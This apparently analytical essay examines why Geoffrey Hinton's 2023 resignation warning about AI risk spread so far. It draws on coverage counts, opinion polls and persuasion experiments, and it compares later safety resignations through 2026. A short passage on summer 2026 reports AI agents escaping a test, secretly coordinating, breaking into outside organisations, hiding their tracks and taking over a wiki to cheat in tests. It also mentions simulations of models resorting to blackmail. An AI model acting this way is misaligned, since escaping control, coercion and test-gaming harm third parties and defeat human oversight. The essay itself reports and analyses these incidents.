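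A daily count of articles on AI risk would be the right way to measure a spike in coverage around 1 May. The baseline would be the average daily count over, for example, the four weeks before the resignation. Subtracting it from the count for each day afterwards and adding up the differences gives the excess coverage. The time the daily count takes to fall halfway back to the baseline shows how long the interest lasted. Media Cloud and GDELT are open databases of online news that could supply the counts. Google's search trends and Wikipedia's daily page views, including those for Hinton's page, are also public.

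### Eleven weeks in spring 2023

Even with a daily count of coverage, it would be hard to separate the effect of Hinton's resignation from that of other AI news. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement eleven weeks later, on 30 May. The pause letter became news in the third of those weeks and Hinton's resignation at the end of the seventh. Yudkowsky's article in Time, the letter from the AAAI leaders, the White House meeting and Altman's testimony to the Senate came in the same period.

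Coverage of one event had not died away when the next one occurred. Suppose, as an illustration, that the pause letter added 100 articles a day at its peak on 29 March. If that extra coverage halved every two weeks, about 20 articles a day would remain on 1 May. If it halved every four weeks, about 44 would remain. A faster decline leaves more of the May coverage to credit to Hinton. It would be hard to tell the rate of decline from the April figures, because new letters and articles kept adding to the coverage.

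The events also had a common cause. Language models had suddenly become much better, and millions of people could try them. Hinton said the performance of these models changed his mind, and it also gave the public and the press a reason to worry. Concern would therefore have risen around the time he resigned even if nobody had reported his resignation. A graph of public concern with his resignation marked on it would suggest a connection, but it would not show that the resignation caused the rise.

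Such events can also change each other's effects. Hinton's warning may have drawn more coverage because the pause letter had already made editors curious about what AI scientists feared. The letter may in turn have looked more respectable once a founder of the field had resigned and said similar things. If so, no fixed share of the rise in coverage can be attributed to either.

Counting only the articles that name Hinton avoids part of the problem, since few people were writing about him in April. The count would measure attention to Hinton quite well, but it would overstate how many articles he added to the total, because some of the reporters who interviewed him in the first week of May would otherwise have written about a different warning. Other news also affects coverage. In his preface to the book edited by Vasterman, Kepplinger notes that a wave of coverage about a minor accident usually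 collapses when a major catastrophe follows. Hinton's story broke on the day First Republic Bank failed, but coverage of it continued.

### Opinion polls before and after 1 May

A month of headlines might raise concern without persuading anyone of Hinton's argument. According to agenda-setting theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw developed in the 1970s, the news media have more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. Bruinsma and colleagues cite supporting research from Sweden, where subjects with a lot of coverage in traditional media came to seem more important to the public over time, while subjects with little coverage did not.

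Four organisations asked American adults relevant questions around the time of the resignation. Monmouth University and YouGov polled before it, Ipsos polled for Reuters shortly after it, and the Pew Research Center asked an identical question before and after.

| Poll | Field dates | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | Around the end of January 2023 | Worry that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race | 55% very or somewhat worried, against 44% in 2015 |
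| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023 | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed, 17% unsure |
| Pew | 12–18 December 2022 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 38% more concerned than excited |
| Pew | 31 July–6 August 2023 | The same | 52% more concerned than excited |
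| Pew | 9–15 June 2025 | The same | 50% more concerned than excited |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll is the closest in time to the resignation. Ipsos began questioning its 4,415 respondents eight days after the Times article, when Hinton had just finished his first round of interviews. Its figure of 61 per cent is 15 points higher than YouGov's 46 per cent from April, but the gap is more likely to come from the polls' wording and methods than from Hinton. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Ipsos asked about "risks", which could be much milder, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Comparing Monmouth's January poll with YouGov's April poll in the same way would suggest that worry fell by nine points, although GPT-4 and the pause letter, which came out between the two polls, are unlikely to have reassured people.

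Pew's figures are better evidence, because the question stayed the same. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points in less than eight months. The increase seems to have lasted, since the figure was still 50 per cent two years later. It can't be attributed to Hinton in particular, because the interval runs from two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT to two months after the extinction statement. Pew's question was also about daily life, so a parent who feared that a child would cheat at school could give the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

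The lasting change in concern is a reason to doubt that one burst of news caused it. Interest in a resignation normally fades within weeks. Concern could stay at that level for two years only if people kept remembering the story or new causes sustained it, and there were many new causes after May 2023.

A smaller pair of surveys asked about extinction without first mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within the next century. About 6.9 per cent of participants included AI in December 2022, and about 12.3 per cent (43 of 350) did in April 2023. The Observatory describes this as growth of 178 per cent, but the second figure is 178 per cent of the first, so the growth was 78 per cent.

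All of that growth came before the resignation. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT may have caused it, and at least 80 per cent of the April participants in every group knew of the chatbot. The Observatory recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they may have heard more about new technology than most Americans. The open question is still a better test of awareness than the polls, because it did not prompt participants to think of AI. Nearly nine in ten did not think of it, so awareness was still low before Hinton left Google.

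### What happens when people read a warning

Experiments avoid the problem of overlapping events because the researcher decides who reads what and when. The Existential Risk Observatory's April survey was also a simple experiment. Seven groups of 50 people each read or watched one item about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions before and after. One group read Yudkowsky's article in Time, and others saw items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Fox News.

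Every item made some participants more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. By the Observatory's measure, the share was 52 per cent in the group that saw the item from The Economist, 48 per cent each for Yudkowsky's article, CNBC and CNN, and around 30 per cent for the two items from Fox News. In groups of 50, the difference between 52 and 48 per cent is two people. Average concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 1.5 points for The Economist and CNN, by 1.3 for Yudkowsky, and by less than one for Fox.

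Yudkowsky's article also raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. A second Time article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, raised it by only about 4 points, which at least suggests that the organisation did not arrange the results to favour itself.

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that trusted sources persuade better. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with fewer than two-thirds for Fox. The Observatory adds that well-known people or professors appeared in the CNBC, CNN and Time items, which may have helped. Both ideas are plausible, but the items also differed in length, argument and style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a trusted messenger from that of a better article. It also had no comparison group that read about something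 else. When a researcher asks people to list causes of extinction just after they have read that AI could be one, they can easily guess which answer the researcher has in mind.

A later experiment used the Times article about Hinton. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, such as "thinking". Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans without training in computer science, again through Prolific, and used the answers of 815. Four groups read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. A fifth read about the dangers of AI, so that the researchers could check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

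The 97 members of the fifth group read excerpts from a long overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, then from the Times article, and then from a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models, including its own, resorted to blackmail. After each text, they answered three comprehension questions. Those on the Times article covered what Hinton was famous for, how he consoled himself about his work, and one immediate danger he had mentioned. The correct answer to the last was a flood of false information.

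Two of the group's opinions clearly changed. On a five-point scale, participants' average view of AI's effect on society became less favourable, falling from 2.25 to 1.85, and their average faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if opinions had changed with how probable they would be if they had not. The factor was about 37 for safety testing, which counts as strong evidence, and about 147,000 for the effect on society. The second figure means that a change almost certainly took place, but it does not measure the size of the change. The fall of 0.40 was a tenth of the scale's range.

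In all the neutral groups, opinions of AI's effect on society and of safety testing rose slightly. So the fifth group probably became more negative because of the warnings, not because they took a long survey about AI.

The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the danger Hinton most wanted people to understand. Agreement with statements about it fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Before the reading, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced system.

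All five groups agreed less after reading, but agreement fell least in the group that read the warnings. Its average dropped by 0.14, compared with 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups that read about language models and about 0.7 in the two that read about recommendation systems. This is consistent with the warnings making people more worried about control while the stronger statements lowered everyone's scores, but it is only a hint because Hou and colleagues did not report a test of this comparison.

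The experiment cannot show how much the Times article contributed, because no participant read it on its own. Participants also read it in 2026, three years after it was published, when almost nine in ten of them had used a chatbot and some must have known Hinton as a Nobel laureate. They answered immediately after reading, so it is unclear whether their opinions lasted.

Hou and colleagues also didn't give any group the same warning from a different person. To find out whether the resignation mattered, researchers would have to give several groups the same text and change only the description of the speaker, for example as someone who still works at Google, has left, or has left with regrets. Hou and colleagues had no reason to do this, since they were interested in how people describe machines.

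## Later resignations with a warning, 2024 to 2026

The departures that followed Hinton's roughly approximate that experiment, which nobody has run. Since 2024 several AI researchers have published warnings as they left their companies. They ranged from senior to almost unknown, and one of the least known reached by far the most people.

### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every field. OpenAI expected leavers to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Journalists revealed the agreements in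 May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not enforce them, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares.

Jan Leike was more senior. He and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, led OpenAI's team working out how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. Both left in the middle of May 2024. Sutskever's farewell was friendly, but Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). By the end of the month Leike was working for Anthropic. His complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, not about whether anyone should build such systems.

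On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI. Going Concern's *The Internet Is Rife with AI Buffoonery This Week* reprints the full text. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistle-blower law did not help much, because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

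They asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would agree not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money an employee had already earned, which is what Kokotajlo had faced. They would set up a way for employees to contact the board, regulators and an independent body anonymously. They would let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information after every other channel had failed.

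Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton had needed none of these protections. A year earlier, Whittaker had accused him of failing to support younger colleagues who were risking their careers, and by endorsing the letter he did support people with more to lose. This only partly answers her criticism, because the letter came from a different group of employees, long after Gebru had lost her job.

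Going Concern, a news site for accountants, compared the AI companies to audit firms, which mostly regulated themselves before the Enron scandal. It ran the letter between an item on a forecaster's 99.9 per cent estimate of the chance of human extinction and one on Google's search engine telling people to eat glue. Saunders told a Senate committee that September that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* cites his testimony as one of the earlier warnings that did not gain wide attention.

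### Sharma in February 2026, Coxon in September

Mrinank Sharma was better qualified to speak about AI safety than most of those who left. He joined Anthropic in August 2023, after his doctorate, and led its Safeguards Research Team from its creation in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied why chatbots flatter their users and had developed defences against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

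Sharma posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril", from AI and several other crises at once, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific. He quoted poetry, and was leaving partly to study it. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) recalls the response as "a minor stir".

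Jacob Coxon was much more junior. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. According to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek report, he had almost no presence online and was not prominent even among campaigners for AI safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

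In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. Hinton, by contrast, had given his own opinion of the technology in 2023 and explained why he had changed his mind, so listeners had to decide whether to trust his judgement. Coxon mainly reported what other people believed, which a junior employee can know as well as anyone, and which those people could confirm or deny.

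Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Jacob Coxon's account almost at once. He replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His reply drew 41 million views. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. When Hinton left Google, by contrast, Jeff Dean thanked him for his work and did not respond to his warnings.

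Coxon was more careful in interviews than the famous sentence suggests. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models, though able to do serious damage by hacking, were not clever enough to outwit humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

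Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. By November, Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. If Sharma had the same terms, his shares had begun to vest long before he left.

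### Other departures in 2026

Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned between Sharma and Coxon. He announced his decision in a July blog post, after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that in his view set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he had already gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Turner objected publicly before leaving, whereas Hinton had raised his objections to the company's military work privately with Sergey Brin in 2018.

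In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. Business Today's *Not nearly careful enough* summarises his argument that AI companies still work by trial and error and need precautions like those of nuclear power and aviation. By then he could present himself as one of a group, and he agreed with "other recently departed staff" that the companies were not careful enough.

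| Person | Left | Position | Main warning | Given up | Published in | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI would not act responsibly with AGI | Risked his vested shares | LessWrong | No figure |
| Leike | May 2024 | Co-head of a safety team, OpenAI | Products came before safety | His post; soon joined Anthropic | X | 6.1 million |
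| Sharma | February 2026 | Head of a safety team, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | His post | X | About 1 million in 48 hours, or over 7 million |
| Turner | July 2026 | Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | No binding limits on military use | His post | Personal blog | No figure |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Shares due in two months | X | Over 170 million |
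| Robinson | By October 2026 | Safety employee, OpenAI | Careless culture | His post | The Atlantic | No figure |

### What the view counts measure

Lichtenberg compared the views of the three posts on X. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, while Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Other reports put Coxon's count at 115 million the day after the post, 159 million a day later and more than 170 million the following week.

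These are counts of views, not people. X records a view each time a post appears on a screen, so a person who scrolls past it three times can add three views. But Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg elsewhere reports the views as "over 100 million accounts".

Sharma's figure is also in doubt. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* says his letter drew more than 7 million views, though it may have counted later than Lichtenberg's source did. Coxon's post had at least a hundred times as many views as Sharma's on Lichtenberg's figures, but its 170 million views are only about 24 times Sharma's 7 million. That gap is still too large to be explained by differences in counting. The higher figure also puts Sharma ahead of Leike. Lichtenberg's article carries a note that Fortune's journalists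 used generative AI for research, and it has at least one mistake about Hinton. It suggests that he gave the New York Times odds of 10 to 20 per cent for a catastrophe, but Metz's article contains no odds.

None of these numbers can be compared with the coverage of Hinton. Newspapers, news agencies and television carried his story in many countries, and nobody has added up how many people read or watched it. A view on X may last a second, while finishing Metz's article took several minutes. The tweet in which Hinton corrected Metz must have had a view count too, but that would measure interest in a remark about Google's conduct, not in the resignation. Coxon's total also omits his news coverage. The Wall Street Journal carried his warning on the day he posted it, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. PBS News Hour opened with the story the next evening, presented by Geoff Bennett, who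 had interviewed Hinton in May 2023. A fair comparison would count the articles in one database that named each man in the first month of coverage.

Even the three posts on X did not have an equal chance of being seen. X's software selects most of what its users see, and the company has changed that software repeatedly since 2024. It favours posts that are already getting attention, so an early push matters a great deal. Newsit reports that Coxon asked friends and people in AI safety for advice after deciding to leave, and that they and a network of researchers at non-profits then gave his posts an early push by sharing them. Within a week the heads of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, that this drew still more attention to the subject.

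### The summer of 2026

The events of July are the bigger obstacle to a comparison. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, from a group of some 1,200 that had secretly coordinated, and many tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic then checked its own records and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Days before Coxon's post, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*.

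Coxon could point to a case of an AI getting round its restrictions, the attack on Hugging Face, which he called a "warning shot". Hinton had no such case to point to when he said in 2023 that this might happen.

DT Next's *Loss of control* is an unusually frank account of how the incidents affected its writer, a journalist. In May 2026 the writer met Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who could not understand why so few reporters covered the risk of extinction. The writer thought the subject premature or even scaremongering and left it alone, but took it up in August because of the break-ins. Kepplinger and Habermeier would expect this change after a key event, and it came a month before Coxon resigned. This is only one journalist's account, but Lambert (2026) gives a similar explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He writes that people had been giving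 warnings for years with little effect, and that in 2026 conditions changed so that the fear could spread.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. He says polls show Americans turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and that 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices by the time Coxon posted. Anger at the companies may well have made people more willing to believe the worst of them, though people can resent higher electricity bills without thinking that AI will kill everyone. The dates don't fit well either. A documentary about the risks of AI came out in March, when opinion was already turning, and its director, Daniel Roher, told the Wall Street Journal he had expected it to have more impact. In the week Coxon resigned, Roher's friends and family began calling to ask what he thought. Hindustan Times reprints the story as *America's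 great AI freakout has begun*.

GPT-4 and the pause letter had prepared the way for Hinton's warning in 2023, and an exclusive in the New York Times gave it an unusually strong start. This contradicts Lichtenberg's further claim that the warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits".

The break-ins don't explain everything, because another warning followed them and had less effect. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Those leaders all outranked Coxon, but the signatories kept their jobs and made a technical request instead of saying that everyone might die.

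Coxon's case is strong evidence that a warning can reach a wide audience without a famous author. He had no prize, title or nickname, yet his post reached an audience that few scientists ever have. Sharma's case shows that resigning from an AI company with a warning is not enough to draw such an audience. He had done so seven months earlier, from a more senior position at the same company and on the same website. But Coxon named two companies, a way to die and a date, while Sharma wrote about wisdom and values, so the summer's events can't account for all of the difference in reach. The two cases also don't show that fame was unimportant for Hinton, who had no break-ins to point to.

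### What commentators made of the series

This coverage mentions Hinton as a predecessor. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or collective statement over safety since 2023 and lists Hinton's first, but does not claim that anyone imitated Hinton. The closest thing to evidence of imitation is still Catherine Olsson's May 2023 tweet about when she might leave Anthropic.

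Reporters who cover AI every day were tired of resignation warnings by September 2026. "Another day, another doomsday AI post," wrote Forlini (2026) in Fortune, who complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about it. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works for Anthropic, said the post made little impression on him at first because Coxon was not the first to leave the company over safety. Both were right that the message was old. The Washington Post pointed out that Hubinger had been saying such things for years. But the reporters were poor judges of how other people would react. Parents at a school hockey match in New Jersey asked their congressman what was going on, and a minister in Miami faced questions about AI at Bible study. Soares said that the message "never broke containment until now", though the coverage of Hinton's resignation in May 2023 suggests that it had.

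The suspicion of self-promotion fell mainly on the companies. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. The Axios reporters disagreed, because insiders had been telling them for months how frightened they were. The charge applies better to an executive than to Coxon, who gave up shares in Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI shares for a time, but calling the company irresponsible seems unlikely to have raised their value. According to Newsit, supporters of faster development accused him of taking part in an organised plan to bring in stricter rules. He says he decided to leave by himself.

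The science writer Philip Ball objected more to the audience's trust than to the speakers' motives. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he is dismayed that the press assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes Emily Bender, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Gebru, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In this view, the press greets industry insiders with wonder whether they promise paradise or extinction, and gives outside critics a short turn as the sceptics. This is a strong objection to Coxon's forecast, since training language models does not teach anyone whether a superintelligence would kill people, but a much weaker one to his report of what his colleagues think.

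### Hinton's standing after 2023

Ball concedes that nobody could call Hinton a foot soldier. The 2024 Nobel Prize gave reporters an introduction for Hinton that any reader understands, and Lichtenberg uses it alongside the old nickname. The prize was for Hinton's early work on neural networks, not for his views on extinction. Ball also repeats the story that Hinton left Google to talk about the dangers of AI, which Hinton had called a myth a year earlier.

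On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him about Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. He said it was "not unreasonable". She answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton had been giving similar odds for at least a year. Derbyshire was asking him whether to believe someone else's warning, as reporters had asked other scientists about his in 2023. Although he had said in the week he left Google that he was "not a policy guy", he also briefed members of Congress that month.

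## Explanations for the reach of the resignation

Few newspaper readers would have recognised Hinton's name in April 2023, but by September 2026 the BBC was asking him whether to believe other people's warnings. There are five plausible explanations for why the news of his resignation travelled so far. First, it was a message against interest, a statement that appears to make its speaker give up money, standing or past commitments. Second, it was a conversion message, in which the speaker says he once held the opposite view and explains why he changed his mind. Third, Hinton was one of the most eminent people in his field. Fourth, a resignation involves a specific person and date, which suits a newspaper better than an argument does. Fifth, millions of people had just tried ChatGPT when he resigned.

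Psychologists have tested how a speaker's personal sacrifice, change of mind and eminence affect whether people believe a message. These experiments did not measure reach, because the experimenters showed participants the message. They still bear on reach indirectly, because reporters and editors decide whom to take seriously before they print anything, and readers pass on what impresses them.

### A warning that appears to cost something

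The classic experiment is *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams. Participants read what looked like a newspaper interview in which either a habitual criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody that they should have less, and if anything turned people against the idea. He was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

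Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, cites this result to show that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. The result doesn't quite show that, because the criminal was asking for harsher treatment of people like himself and had something to lose. Hinton was a wealthy man of 75 leaving a part-time job, so he is closer to the textbook's speaker with nothing to gain than to the criminal in the experiment.

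In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) explained why speakers who go against expectations persuade. Students read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some read that the speaker was a politician with a business background, or that his audience supported the company. Others read that he was an environmentalist politician, or that he was talking to environmentalists. Students found the same speech more persuasive when it went against what they expected of the speaker.

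The three psychologists distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture of the facts, while reporting bias means that they know the facts but have a reason not to state them openly. A speaker who says something unexpected seems to have overcome whichever bias the audience suspected.

Readers could suspect Hinton of two kinds of bias. A Google vice-president has a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of Google's products, which is reporting bias, and a man who has worked on neural networks for fifty years will probably think well of them. Hinton had reporting bias in mind when he said his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left.

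If a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, Hinton's should have been most credible in March, when he talked about extinction on CBS while Google was still paying him. By May he was no longer under the pressure that made such a warning surprising. The explanation works only if people believed he had given up his job in order to give the warning. They had good reason to believe this, because his tweet of 1 May said he had left so that he could speak out. He also mentioned his age that day, but far fewer people heard about that.

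A visible sacrifice seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to spread. Several people gave up more than Hinton did and received less attention. Kokotajlo left OpenAI expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, the largest financial sacrifice in any of these cases. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, and the press wrote mainly about how they had lost them. Sharma gave up the leadership of a safety team and attracted only a little attention. The pause letter made front pages, although most of its signatories gave up nothing by signing it.

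Gebru's case also shows that people can lose something by speaking out without surprising anyone. She was a known critic of biased software when Google objected to her paper, so people would have expected its argument from her. Eagly and her colleagues would predict no added credibility for it, whatever she lost afterwards.

### The same argument in numbers

The reasoning behind a message against interest follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. In a made-up example, a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an expert has strong grounds for alarm. The expert then issues a warning. The listener considers how likely the warning would be if the expert had such grounds, and how likely it would be if the expert did not.

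A habitual warner would speak with probability 0.95 if he had strong grounds and 0.80 if he didn't. If a listener initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he has strong grounds, hearing the warning raises her estimate to only about 6 per cent (0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06).

A Google pioneer has reasons to stay silent whether or not he has strong grounds. If he would speak with probability 0.30 when he had them and 0.03 when he didn't, the same calculation now gives a 34 per cent chance that he had strong grounds, given that he spoke.

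| Speaker (all numbers invented) | Chance of a warning with strong grounds | Chance of a warning without them | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual warner | 0.95 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Google pioneer | 0.30 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Pioneer whose retirement makes speaking cheap | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14% |
| The same, if retirement also frees those with strong grounds | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two chances. The pioneer is ten times as likely to speak if he has strong grounds as if he doesn't, while the habitual warner is only 1.2 times as likely. The habitual warner may have much better reasons than the pioneer, but the listener has to read them to find out, because she can infer almost nothing from the fact that he is speaking. Yudkowsky was a habitual warner in this sense in 2023, having given his warning for about twenty years.

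Retirement at 75 weakens the evidence. If it makes speaking easier, so that a pioneer without strong grounds would speak with probability 0.10, the listener's estimate falls from 34 per cent to 14. That figure is somewhat too low, because retirement would also make it easier for a pioneer with strong grounds to speak. Raising that probability to 0.60 brings the estimate back up to 24 per cent. A reader of the Times article on 1 May was roughly in the position of the listener in the second row. Someone who read the Spectator interview, in which Hinton gave his age as his first reason, was nearer to one of the last two rows.

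Newspapers report the pioneers who speak out and not those who have nothing to say, which complicates the calculation. Suppose 20 pioneers would all have the same grounds for alarm, each decides independently whether to speak, and the listener learns only that at least one has. With the numbers in the second row, somebody will almost certainly speak if the grounds are strong, but there is also a 46 per cent chance that somebody will speak if they are not, so the listener's estimate rises only to about 10 per cent. In the real case, she could also have looked up what the other pioneers thought. LeCun publicly disagreed with Hinton, and anyone moved by one Turing Award winner should have given some weight to the other.

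Her estimate of 34 per cent is the chance that Hinton has strong grounds for alarm, not the chance that machines will take over.

The example also links the warning's effect on belief to its reach. Before anyone speaks, the listener should expect a warning from the habitual warner with a probability of about 81 per cent and one from the Google pioneer with a probability of about 4 per cent. Because the pioneer's warning is more surprising, it is both more informative to her and more newsworthy.

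### A change of mind

In *The convert as a credible communicator* (1975), John Levine and Ronald Valle tested whether converts are more convincing. They compared four versions of a warning against alcohol by a former alcoholic with one by a lifelong teetotaller. The former alcoholic spoke either in the first person or impersonally, and had once drunk either about as much as the participants did or a great deal more. The teetotaller's message was identical to the impersonal ones. Participants rated all four of the former alcoholic's versions as more persuasive than the teetotaller's. They preferred the first-person versions to the impersonal ones, and the extreme drinker to the moderate one.

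Hinton's story resembles the most successful version. It was personal, and the nickname "godfather" made him about as extreme a convert as the subject could offer. However, a former alcoholic knows things about drinking that a teetotaller doesn't, so participants may have been responding to his experience rather than his conversion. Hinton, by contrast, had the same knowledge of neural networks before and after he changed his mind.

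A more recent experiment is closer to Hinton's case because the speaker had changed his mind about a technology. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, had helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops. In 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he now supported them. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos cut from the speech.

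In the first video, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas simply argued for the crops. He said they need less insecticide and bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, who want them enough to pirate them. He also called the technology safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second video, which was slightly shorter, he made the same four points as corrections of "myths" he used to believe. In the third, which ran for more than three minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he defended the science on climate change while fighting the science on crops, and had then read more of the crop research.

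Lyons and colleagues tested two explanations for why a convert is persuasive. People may trust a speaker more when he admits a mistake, because doing so is embarrassing and he may lose friends over it, or the contrast between his old and new views may make his arguments look stronger. They therefore asked participants to rate Lynas's honesty, expertise and other aspects of credibility, and separately to rate each of his four arguments.

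The conversion videos changed opinions mainly by making the arguments seem stronger. People who saw either conversion video rated the arguments about 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the plain one. They rated the speaker's credibility only 0.02 points higher for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, and neither difference was statistically significant. When Lyons and colleagues traced the effect on opinions of the crops, argument strength accounted for about 0.15 points on their attitude scale and credibility for about 0.01.

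For the longer conversion video, Lyons and colleagues report no effect through credibility, but they give a 95 per cent interval of 0.0023 to 0.0234 for that path. An interval that excludes zero would normally count as evidence of an effect, so a minus sign may be missing. Even if the figures are correct, the path is less than a tenth as large as the one through argument strength.

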